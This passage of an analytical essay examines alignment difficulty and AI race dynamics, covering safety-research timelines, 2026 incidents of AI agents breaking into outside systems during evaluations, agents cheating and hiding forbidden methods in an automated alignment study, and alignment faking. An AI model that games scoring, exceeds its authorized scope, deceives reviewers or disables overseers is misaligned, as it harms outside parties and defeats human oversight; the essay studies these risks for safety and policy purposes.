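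Alfour's example is a reason to test models with the tools and freedoms they will have when deployed, but it doesn't show that such tests are impossible. Christiano's confidence depends on laboratory failures being similar enough to the dangerous ones that the same remedy would work on both.

### Safety research against a deadline

In Gan's model, misjudging the productivity of safety research could defeat a plan for safe development. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the total monthly hazard from three frontier companies below 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent per company. It also promises to delay each level of capability by no more than twelve months, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up. A takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed can therefore last at most 30.

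Without any protection from safety research, the most capable model of the takeoff has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the allowed ceiling. Researchers would have to halve this hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. At the productivity Gan assumes, a laboratory that devoted all its compute to safety research would take 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 of the 30 months in total.

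If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the same reduction takes about 34 months and the plan fails. Rearranging the work cannot help, because the calculation already assumes that the laboratory does only safety research from the first day. The regulator can keep both promises only if productivity is at least about 57% of the assumed value (17.2/30).

Even this threshold is generous, because a laboratory that puts all its compute into safety has none left to build the next model. Gan assumes that laboratories normally devote 5 percent of their compute to safety, and at that share the reduction would take about 47 months. Twenty times as much compute speeds up the research less than threefold because returns diminish.

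Gan also works out a plan that includes development and begins with a year of only safety research. The plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is an open question whether any plan would succeed. At 0.69, customers would get no AI services until the takeoff ended at month 30, and would lose 13 percent of the value of those services over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, the smallest loss under a plan of this kind would be only 4.1 percent. Slow research therefore also raises the alignment tax, as does uncertainty about how slow it will be.

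The factor of 57 comes from scenario assumptions, not measurements. It depends on the AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk for a full-speed takeoff and on Gan's choice of how steeply danger rises with capability. With the same ceiling, a final model one tenth as dangerous would need only 2.5 halvings, which would take about 15 months even at half the assumed productivity. Gan also assumes that the regulator can measure the hazard, that laboratories obey, and that research on weak models fully protects people from much stronger ones. If half of the knowledge from that early research became useless during the takeoff, the plan that begins with a year of safety research would fail even at the assumed productivity.

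### Solutions that only appear to work

When people know that alignment is hard, careful developers keep their restrictions in place, and most of the danger comes from defectors. If alignment only seems to be solved, careful developers remove the restrictions in good faith. An inspector would find no violation, and a popular alignment method could spread the same hidden defect to many systems.

In his *Alignment Newsletter*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah writes that most machine-learning researchers expect to try many things until something works, while MIRI expects trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work. He thinks this is probably the main disagreement between them.

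Trial and error is a reliable way to find alignment methods only if safety tests catch nearly all the failures. Suppose that one in fifty candidate methods works and always passes the tests, while the others pass one time in ten. Then only about one in six of the methods that pass works. If faulty methods passed only one time in a thousand, about 95 percent of the methods that passed would work. Catching nearly all the failures becomes harder if models can recognize a test and behave well during it.

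Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that models are getting better at telling when someone is evaluating them. But he considers the misaligned behavior found so far easy to detect. The models wrote out their misaligned reasoning, made little successful effort to hide it, and misbehaved in fictional scenarios researchers had set up to provoke them.

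### Whether evidence of difficulty brings restraint

Christiano argued that even a proof that alignment is impossible would be useful. Nobody wants to build an AI that works against them, so people who knew they could not align a system would be more likely to agree not to build it. In 2016, he thought AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence that alignment is impossible before they seriously considered another approach to AI or the coordination needed to manage without alignment.

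People's past indifference is weak evidence against this argument if they had little reason to worry. According to Shah, Christiano thought the case for AI risk was not yet very compelling, so he could hope that better evidence would change people's minds. MIRI thought the case was already compelling, so it was pessimistic about how people would respond to more evidence.

Researchers are unlikely to prove in time that alignment is impossible, however. Christiano himself pointed out that such a claim has to rule out every solution anyone might devise. Evidence that alignment is difficult is more likely to come from models that misbehave, so his argument applies best when failures are visible. It offers little reassurance if alignment only appears to be solved.

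In his debate with Alfour, Christiano expected concern about the risks to delay AI by three to six months if they looked "significant-but-kind-of-subtle", and by one to two years in his median bad scenario. He expected alignment to receive 5 to 50 percent of total investment, depending on how serious the danger looked, while Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent.

Christiano also described evidence he thought would persuade the leading companies. In his example, an overseer corrects a model whenever it tries to cheat, so the model behaves well. Researchers then train a more capable version, which disables the overseer at the first opportunity, without any earlier failed attempts. Alfour doubted that bad behavior in a laboratory would persuade anyone, and expected a dangerous AI to wait until it was strong enough to succeed in the real world. Christiano accepted that a convincing demonstration might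 lead to only a short delay if people could neither fix the problem nor estimate the risk precisely.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Although the attack was not an attempt to take over anything, it counts against part of Alfour's prediction, because the agents did serious harm outside the laboratory while people could still stop them.

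OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company later paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Later that month, after further incidents, it paused training and other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

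OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its own models had breached three outside organizations during evaluations, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

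These decisions support Christiano's claim that developers respond to visible failures, even when doing so costs them money. But the pauses that ended had lasted weeks, well short of the three to six months he expected for subtle risks. The comparison is imperfect, because he was predicting an overall delay to AI and the September pause had no fixed end. Each company was also responding mainly to failures in its own systems, which it can do without believing that alignment in general is surprisingly hard. The restraint Christiano hoped for would require competitors to stop too, including those that had not suffered an incident.

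### Failures that researchers can measure

Evidence from the same summer suggests that researchers can fix some alignment failures quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to correct ten known problems in small open-weight models. The problems included deception, inventing facts, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safeguards).

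For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, and train the target model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents could see one another's findings. The rules forbade training on the benchmark data or copying the behavior of a stronger model. The scoring program also rejected methods that made the target model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

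The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed, averaged over three to five safety benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 40 percent.

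For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's performance on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the problem in almost every case when another AI tried to provoke bad behavior in a conversation with the model. When the agents developed methods against only one benchmark instead of several, those methods did not generalize.

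Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its advantage was probably luck.

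Another experiment more closely resembled using an earlier generation of AI to help align a later one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some early alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65 percent, using around 2,400 training examples. The finished Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent. These scores cover only the ten problems, and Chen and colleagues caution that they are weak evidence about alignment overall.

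For failures that people can already measure, the results suggest short research times and a low alignment tax, at least on the abilities tested. If AI made all safety research twice as productive, the 17 months in Gan's example would shrink to less than nine. But the agents improve a method by watching its score, so they cannot do this for a failure that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may appear only when AI works on a task for several days. Each experiment would then take much longer than half an hour, and alignment could progress more slowly than capability.

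Monitors also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, and none became the final method for any problem. But their agents did not try very hard to avoid detection. On a task without an objective score, a more determined agent could present a faulty method as a success, and human reviewers might not notice.

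The experiment bears on an older disagreement about what kind of problem alignment is. Christiano expected researchers to solve a clean algorithmic problem, or prove it impossible, within about ten years. If alignment was messier, he thought it would probably break down into a long list of relatively easy tasks. Shah doubted that alignment was a clean problem, because nobody could state it without vague notions such as "trying to do something".

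Ten years after Christiano's essay, researchers have found neither a general solution nor a proof of impossibility, which favors Shah's description. The ten problems the agents made progress on look like items on Christiano's list of easier tasks, but nobody knows how many items are missing from that list.

### Developers' own assessments

Anthropic's public risk assessments were reassuring for most of 2026. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic was more cautious in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

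Outside readers had already questioned the earlier assessments. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's thoroughness but argues that the "very low" verdict is more confident than its methods justify. Several reassuring conclusions depend on comparisons or evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt. The critique warns that a developer could sincerely judge a model safe on evidence too weak to show it, which is how an apparent solution would gain acceptance. It does not claim that the model is unsafe.

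Alignment risk also depends on how capable a model is. A small tendency to misbehave matters more in a model that can do more damage, so the risk can rise even as alignment improves. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this is already happening because capability is advancing faster than alignment. He quotes Anthropic's rating of the risk for Opus 4.8 as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview".

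Mowshowitz adds that the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety. In Gan's scenario, for example, most of the danger in a full-speed takeoff comes in the last three months. A laboratory would therefore have about a 71 percent chance of reaching those months without a catastrophe, and its record up to then would reveal little about the danger ahead.

### What current models reveal about later ones

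Current models have behaved better than some researchers expected. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the AI researcher David Dalrymple said that models are more aligned than he had anticipated, though the low end of his range for existential risk from AI is still 5 percent. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, warned in the same article that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

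Hubinger agrees on both points, calling most current language models "pretty well aligned" in his essay but expecting the problem to get harder. He uses a scale by his colleague Chris Olah, on which aligning AI could be as hard as building a steam engine, carrying out the Apollo program, or settling P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Hubinger expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away bad behavior they can easily detect, but he has seen little evidence against alignment being as hard as the Apollo program.

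People can still check what current models do. They can read a record of a model's work, decide whether it did anything wrong, and change its training. They sometimes need another AI's help with long records, but only because there is so much to read. They could not reliably check a system smarter than themselves, because its mistakes or deceptions might be too subtle for them to notice.

Developers also need models to behave well for the right reasons, so that good behavior continues where nobody can check it. At the start of 2024, Hubinger described three ways in which training might fail to achieve this:

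- Learning to predict enormous amounts of text might by itself produce a misaligned model. He gave this a 5 to 10 percent chance of being catastrophic, and has since lowered the estimate to between 1 and 5 percent.
- Reinforcement learning might accidentally bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate from its training text. He gave this a 10 to 15 percent chance of being catastrophic. Researchers have seen such characters, but only ones that were easy to recognize.
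- Extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might reward a model for acquiring money and influence. He gave this a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic.

Hubinger worries most about the danger from long tasks, which he thinks has barely been tested in current models. A system that pursues goals over months has reason to protect those goals from being changed, and it could do so by pretending to share its developers' aims. Once it pretends well enough, training based only on results no longer corrects it. Good behavior from models with little training on long tasks is therefore weak evidence of how models with extensive training of this kind will behave.

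Optimists reply that developers will not have to make this leap all at once. They can use an aligned model to supervise a slightly more capable successor, correct whatever goes wrong, and repeat. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 offers modest support for this. The method becomes much less reliable if one generation has a hidden defect, since a misaligned model that helps train its successor could pass on its own goals, even if it were not capable of taking over the world itself.

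Shah was optimistic for a similar reason. He expected problems to appear in advance and researchers to solve them, because nobody wants an unaligned AI. In an interview with AI Impacts, he put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI at about 90 percent, even without extra effort from people especially concerned about humanity's long-term future. But his optimism depended on gradual progress. If AI advanced in a sudden jump, he put the chance of disaster at 70 percent, though he was very unsure of that figure. Adam Gleave, another researcher AI Impacts interviewed, gave only about a 10 percent probability that alignment is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view, in which any design not based on mathematical principles is unsafe.

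MIRI expects something like a jump in how AI systems generalize, even if benchmark scores rise smoothly. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, calls this the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point a system's abilities will begin to carry over to a very wide range of problems, while its alignment carries over less well and many of the properties that had kept it safe break down. If he is right, researchers' alignment methods could pass every test on weaker systems and still fail at the transition.

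The steady rise in overall capability is some evidence against any kind of sudden change, but it doesn't directly test this claim. A model's goals could generalize differently even while its scores followed the usual trend.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says he is pessimistic largely because almost nobody works on the technical challenges he considers most central, not because he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult technically, as is commonly believed. He thinks getting an AGI to aim at any chosen goal is harder than deciding what the goal should be. If he is right, the amount of safety research is a poor measure of progress. In Gan's model, every month of safety research reduces the danger, but a month spent on problems that disappear with the next generation of AI would give no protection later.

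Hubinger proposes studying the harder problems early by building "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. Because researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can check whether a test detects the defect and whether a remedy removes it. He thinks they can probably now do this for misalignment that arises from training on long tasks. He also hopes that tools for examining a model's internals will remain useful as AI improves, because a more capable model may act more convincingly without getting better at hiding its thinking. Success with these models would still leave some doubt, since a deliberate defect may be easier to find than one that training produces by accident.

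## Fragmented development

Some danger would remain if even one company ignored a cheap and reliable alignment method, so the risk also depends on how many developers there are and how they compete.

Development can be fragmented because there are many developers, because they are close together in capability, or because the means to build or copy a model are widely available. Any of these can occur alone. If twenty companies were building frontier AI but the leader was five years ahead, the leader could stop for a year of testing and keep its place. If there were only two companies and they were a week apart, the leader would lose its place by stopping that long. And a company with no competitors could still give millions of people access to its best model by publishing the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with suitable hardware run or modify it.

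### One defector among many

Christiano worried that a few defectors could overtake an honest majority, and each additional developer is another chance for that to begin. If each of n developers has a probability q of dropping agreed restrictions, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one defects is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each developer has a 5 percent chance, the combined risk is 14 percent for three developers, 40 percent for ten and 64 percent for twenty. For twenty developers to be no riskier than three, the chance for each would have to fall to about 0.8 percent.

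The 5 percent figure is invented, and the result depends just as much on the assumption that developers defect independently. Real developers face many of the same pressures, such as impatient investors or news of a rival's breakthrough. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a crisis in which each developer has a 50 percent chance of defecting, and that nobody defects otherwise. Each developer's overall chance of defecting is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one defects is now about 9 percent with three developers and 10 percent with ten or twenty, so adding developers makes little difference.

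But when a crisis comes, about ten of the twenty developers defect together, whereas developers who choose independently usually defect one or two at a time. If a single defector is enough to cause a catastrophe, independent choices are more dangerous. A shared crisis could be worse if the honest majority could contain one or two defectors but not ten.

One company's defection can also lead others to defect. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could reduce risk step by step without a law if they all trusted the same outside assessments of one another. But it considers this arrangement very fragile, because any frontier company could restart the race by leaving. The 40 percent figure for ten developers would then be the chance that the whole agreement collapses.

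### Who pays for caution

Competition can lead even a company that takes the danger seriously to release a model too early. A developer that delays a model for more testing bears the full cost in lost customers and investment, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a delay would cost a company $5 billion and prevent $50 billion in expected harm, of which $1 billion would fall on the company and its owners. The company would lose less by releasing the model at once, even though the delay would prevent ten times as much harm as it cost.

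A monopoly would also ignore most of the harm to others, but waiting would cost it less because its customers would have no competitor to switch to. If the same delay cost it only $500 million, self-interest would lead it to wait.

One company's caution also does less to reduce the danger when others carry on. If three companies are equally dangerous and one stops, the total danger falls by at most a third, and by less if the other two gain its customers and researchers and speed up as a result.

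An agreement to slow down together would solve this problem, but agreements get harder to reach as the number of parties grows. Three developers form three pairs that must trust each other, while twenty form 190. If every developer has to join and each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all join is 73 percent with three developers and 12 percent with twenty.

A government can avoid this by imposing the same rule on everyone. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require each frontier company to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. They would then have little reason to disguise ordinary development as safety work, because competitors would benefit from it too.

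Publication would also address another problem with fragmentation, that competitors may keep safety findings to themselves. Suppose three companies each made a different discovery that would halve a developer's hazard. If they pooled their discoveries, each would cut its hazard to an eighth instead of a half. Real discoveries overlap, so the gain would be smaller. But compulsory publication could make the research less relevant, because companies might keep their best production code out of experiments they had to disclose.

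Competition sometimes encourages safety too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes "races to the top", in which companies scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Companies may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. This last incentive is weakest for defects that appear only in much more capable systems, because customers have no way to check for them.

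### Defecting in good faith

A developer might drop restrictions because it sincerely believes its system is safe, not to gain an advantage. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show how a group whose members all want the common good can still act too often, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, each member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the action for a beneficial one. The probability that somebody acts is about 50 percent in a group of four, 58 percent in a group of five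 and 97 percent in a group of twenty. This happens even though nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic member's estimate determines whether anyone acts.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many others could have brought in wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

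In AI, the company that interprets its safety tests most favorably may be the first to remove a restriction. A company could guard against the unilateralist's curse by asking why everyone else has held back, and by requiring stronger evidence as the number of developers grows. Deciding together helps even more, since a majority in the group of five would wrongly favor the harmful action only about 3 percent of the time.

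Scientists have sometimes held back together in this way. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. AI companies have much more money at stake than those researchers did.

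The size of the curse also depends on how independent the companies' errors are. AI companies use similar training methods and read the same research, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. When companies share errors, adding another company increases the risk less than the model implies, but a vote among the companies also gives less protection.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted against prevailing opinion have often done great good, and cites Ignaz Semmelweis, a pioneer of medical hygiene, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not support a case for more conformity. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made people act alone less often than would have been best.

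This reply fits frontier AI well. Semmelweis and Tubman acted against powerful opposition, whereas an AI company that releases a more capable model can expect revenue and investment. According to the objection itself, some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution, though well-meaning people acting alone are a minor factor there.

### A model of the race

The calculations so far treat each developer's carefulness as fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead ask how careful teams choose to be when each wants to build a powerful AI first.

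Each of n teams has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, ability matters more than skipping precautions. If μ is 2, for example, the gap between the most and least able possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

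A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The simplest case is the one in which teams know nobody's ability, not even their own. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε whenever the team would have won anyway, or ε/n on average. These balance when

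s = μ/(e·n),

and teams take full precautions if this is 1 or more. At that level no team gains by changing its safety alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win in the first place, and so has less to lose by taking a risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

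| What teams know about ability | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A disaster is less likely when there are fewer teams or less enmity between them. For five teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, halving the enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. With no enmity, teams without this knowledge would take full precautions, however many teams there were.

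The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's ability. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate. When everyone's ability is public, the strongest team's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes few precautions if a rival is close behind.

Openness can be safer than secrecy, however. If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 56 percent when two teams each know only their own ability, but 42 percent when both teams' abilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need for an agreement.

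Adding teams can also lower the risk if teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than precautions. With μ at 6 and enmity e at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 2.1 percent for two teams but 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams cut precautions here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. But this exception applies where the danger is already small. With μ at 2 and the same enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent.

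These percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts for AI. The model has a single race with one winner, and teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the model leaves out Christiano's concern about defectors who catch up later. In reality, more developers could make everyone less careful and also increase the number who might defect.

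### How far apart developers are

The leading companies have been close in capability since early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The count appears to be by model, so some of the changes may be companies overtaking their own earlier models.

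The ranking of the leading models is also uncertain. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from about 156 to 167, which includes the Google and Anthropic scores. A company could hardly count on such a small, uncertain lead to give it time for extra testing.

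These small gaps may not last, because a lead of a few months can become very large during a short takeoff, as in Gan's scenario. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next for the whole world. Companies that expect this have more reason to race beforehand, so development could shift from being dangerously fragmented before the takeoff to being dangerously concentrated after it.

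Open-weight models spread capability well beyond the leading companies. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them, and users can train away the safeguards. *Epoch AI's Open-weight models* collects estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, the average lag in general capability was about three months. Since January 2026, it has averaged four months, or 8 points on the capability index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model trails closed models by six to seven months.

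An agreement among the leading companies would therefore keep a new capability out of general use only briefly, unless it also covered the developers of open-weight models. The cost of hardware offers limited protection, since Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. But these estimates come from benchmarks, and a model can match an older one on tests while doing worse at long, messy tasks. Running many copies at once also takes far more hardware than running one.

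A delay of four to seven months helps defenders who can use the stronger closed models first, because they can find and fix weaknesses before the capability becomes freely available. But they also have to deliver those fixes. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

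Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This is often cheaper than working out independently how to produce the same behavior. It also reduces the reward for being first, since competitors benefit from part of the leader's investment. The Institute for Progress wants US agencies and Congress to help companies stop rivals from distilling their models without permission.

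More reassuringly, a developer that relies on distillation can approach the leader but will find it hard to overtake. The AI Futures Project attributes much of Chinese companies' progress to distilling American models and using American algorithms, and concludes that slowing the US frontier would also slow China. Such followers differ from Christiano's defectors, who pull ahead of the majority, but they are still dangerous if a model somewhat behind the frontier is already capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

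### Coordination among companies

Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition can weaken a promise to pause development. The company had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it revised the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

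There is a reasonable case for this condition, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company adopted it, none would have to pause when several were close together, which has been the usual situation since 2024. The condition resembles the public-information case in the racing model, where the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Companies can still choose restraint, as Anthropic did when it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer.

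A rule that binds everyone avoids this problem, which may explain why employees of competing companies asked the US government for help with pacing in their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The Institute for Progress notes that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could cover many different policies. It also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have all suggested they would support managing the pace of AI.

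Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but did not commit his company to anything.

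Three days later, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. But if each company decides alone when to delay, whichever one waits is still at a disadvantage.

The promises by Anthropic and OpenAI concern access for evaluators and do not limit how fast either company may advance. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September does not limit this either. The Associated Press describes it as covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. These releases don't show that the commitments have failed, because releases are a poor measure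 of how quickly companies are training their next models.

Embedded evaluators could still make an agreement on pace more feasible. Companies are more likely to hold back if someone they trust can confirm that their rivals are holding back too. The evaluators would need access to models that a company uses only internally, and every leading company would have to let them in. A company that refused could continue development in secret while the others disclosed their plans.

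### One project instead of several

Merging the leading companies would remove much of the need for agreements between them. Forethought examined this proposal for Western AGI development and tentatively concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It also wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals, so a small group could keep them for itself. Forethought worries that such a group might stage a coup, perhaps with AI systems secretly loyal to it. Close ties between the project and the US government would leave fewer independent centers of power to resist a coup.

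The effect of a single project on security is uncertain. It would have fewer separate systems to protect and could draw on government expertise, but it would be a more valuable target and might face serious attacks sooner. If it grew large enough, it could also have more people and buildings to secure than the separate companies would have had. Forethought expects theft to become harder overall, but more so for ordinary criminals than for China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal the model.

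Merging could also combine the United States' compute and lengthen its lead, which would give it more time to slow down later. But China might respond by centralizing its own development, and a project that a government had created to win a race might be politically difficult to stop.

Relying on a single project also creates a single point of failure, but having several projects reduces the risk only under certain conditions. If each of three projects independently has a 10 percent chance of building a system with a catastrophic hidden defect, the chance that at least one does so is 27 percent, and the chance that all three do is 0.1 percent. Having three projects therefore nearly triples the risk if one defective system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but is far safer than having one if the sound systems can detect and contain a defective one. A shared training method would weaken both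 effects, because the same defect could appear in all three systems.

Safe AI systems must be able to stop a defective one, and their owners must be willing to use them to do so. Building the safe systems a few months earlier might not help much if attacking is easier than defending, as it may be with engineered viruses.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, compare a US national project with lightly regulated private development. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. They judge that a national project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people would get hold of dangerous models, but would raise the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high. They prefer an international system that could halt dangerous AI development. Their risk ratings are judgments that depend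 on MIRI's view that nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

The more likely an AI takeover is, the less the danger of concentrated human power should count against a merger, because that danger exists only if people remain in control of the AI. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely, and that competition makes it much more likely, could accept a single project despite Forethought's concerns. Forethought itself expects a merger to reduce the risk of takeover only slightly, because regulation could restrain several companies without merging them.

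As a compromise, one project could train the most capable models while many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. This could remove the race to train ever larger models and still give the public a choice of services. Forethought considers such checks on the project less reliable than real competition because they would be government policy, which is easier to reverse. It also asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it became powerful enough.

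## Tense or dysfunctional politics

A law that binds every AI company in one country leaves companies abroad free to carry on, and a government may be unable to pass such a law at all. Christiano listed a "tense or dysfunctional" political situation as one condition, but tension between states and dysfunction within them can occur separately. Well-run states may distrust each other too much to slow AI development, and friendly states that want to slow it may fail because their legislatures are deadlocked.

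### Why hostile states take more risks

Hostility makes a government more willing to risk an accident, because losing to the rival looks worse. Suppose a government values winning an AI race at 100 and a disaster at 0. A shortcut in safety testing would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent but add a 5 percent risk of disaster. If the other country is friendly and its victory would be worth 90, the shortcut lowers the expected value from 95 to about 91, so the government keeps testing. If the other country is an enemy and its victory would be worth only 10, the shortcut raises the expected value from 55 to about 61. But the enemy can reason the same way, and if both take the shortcut, each again has an even chance of winning. Even if the total risk of disaster is still only 5 percent, the expected value for each falls from 55 to about 52.

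The first atomic bomb is a historical example. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the US government to allow time for more calculations. His team found this very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

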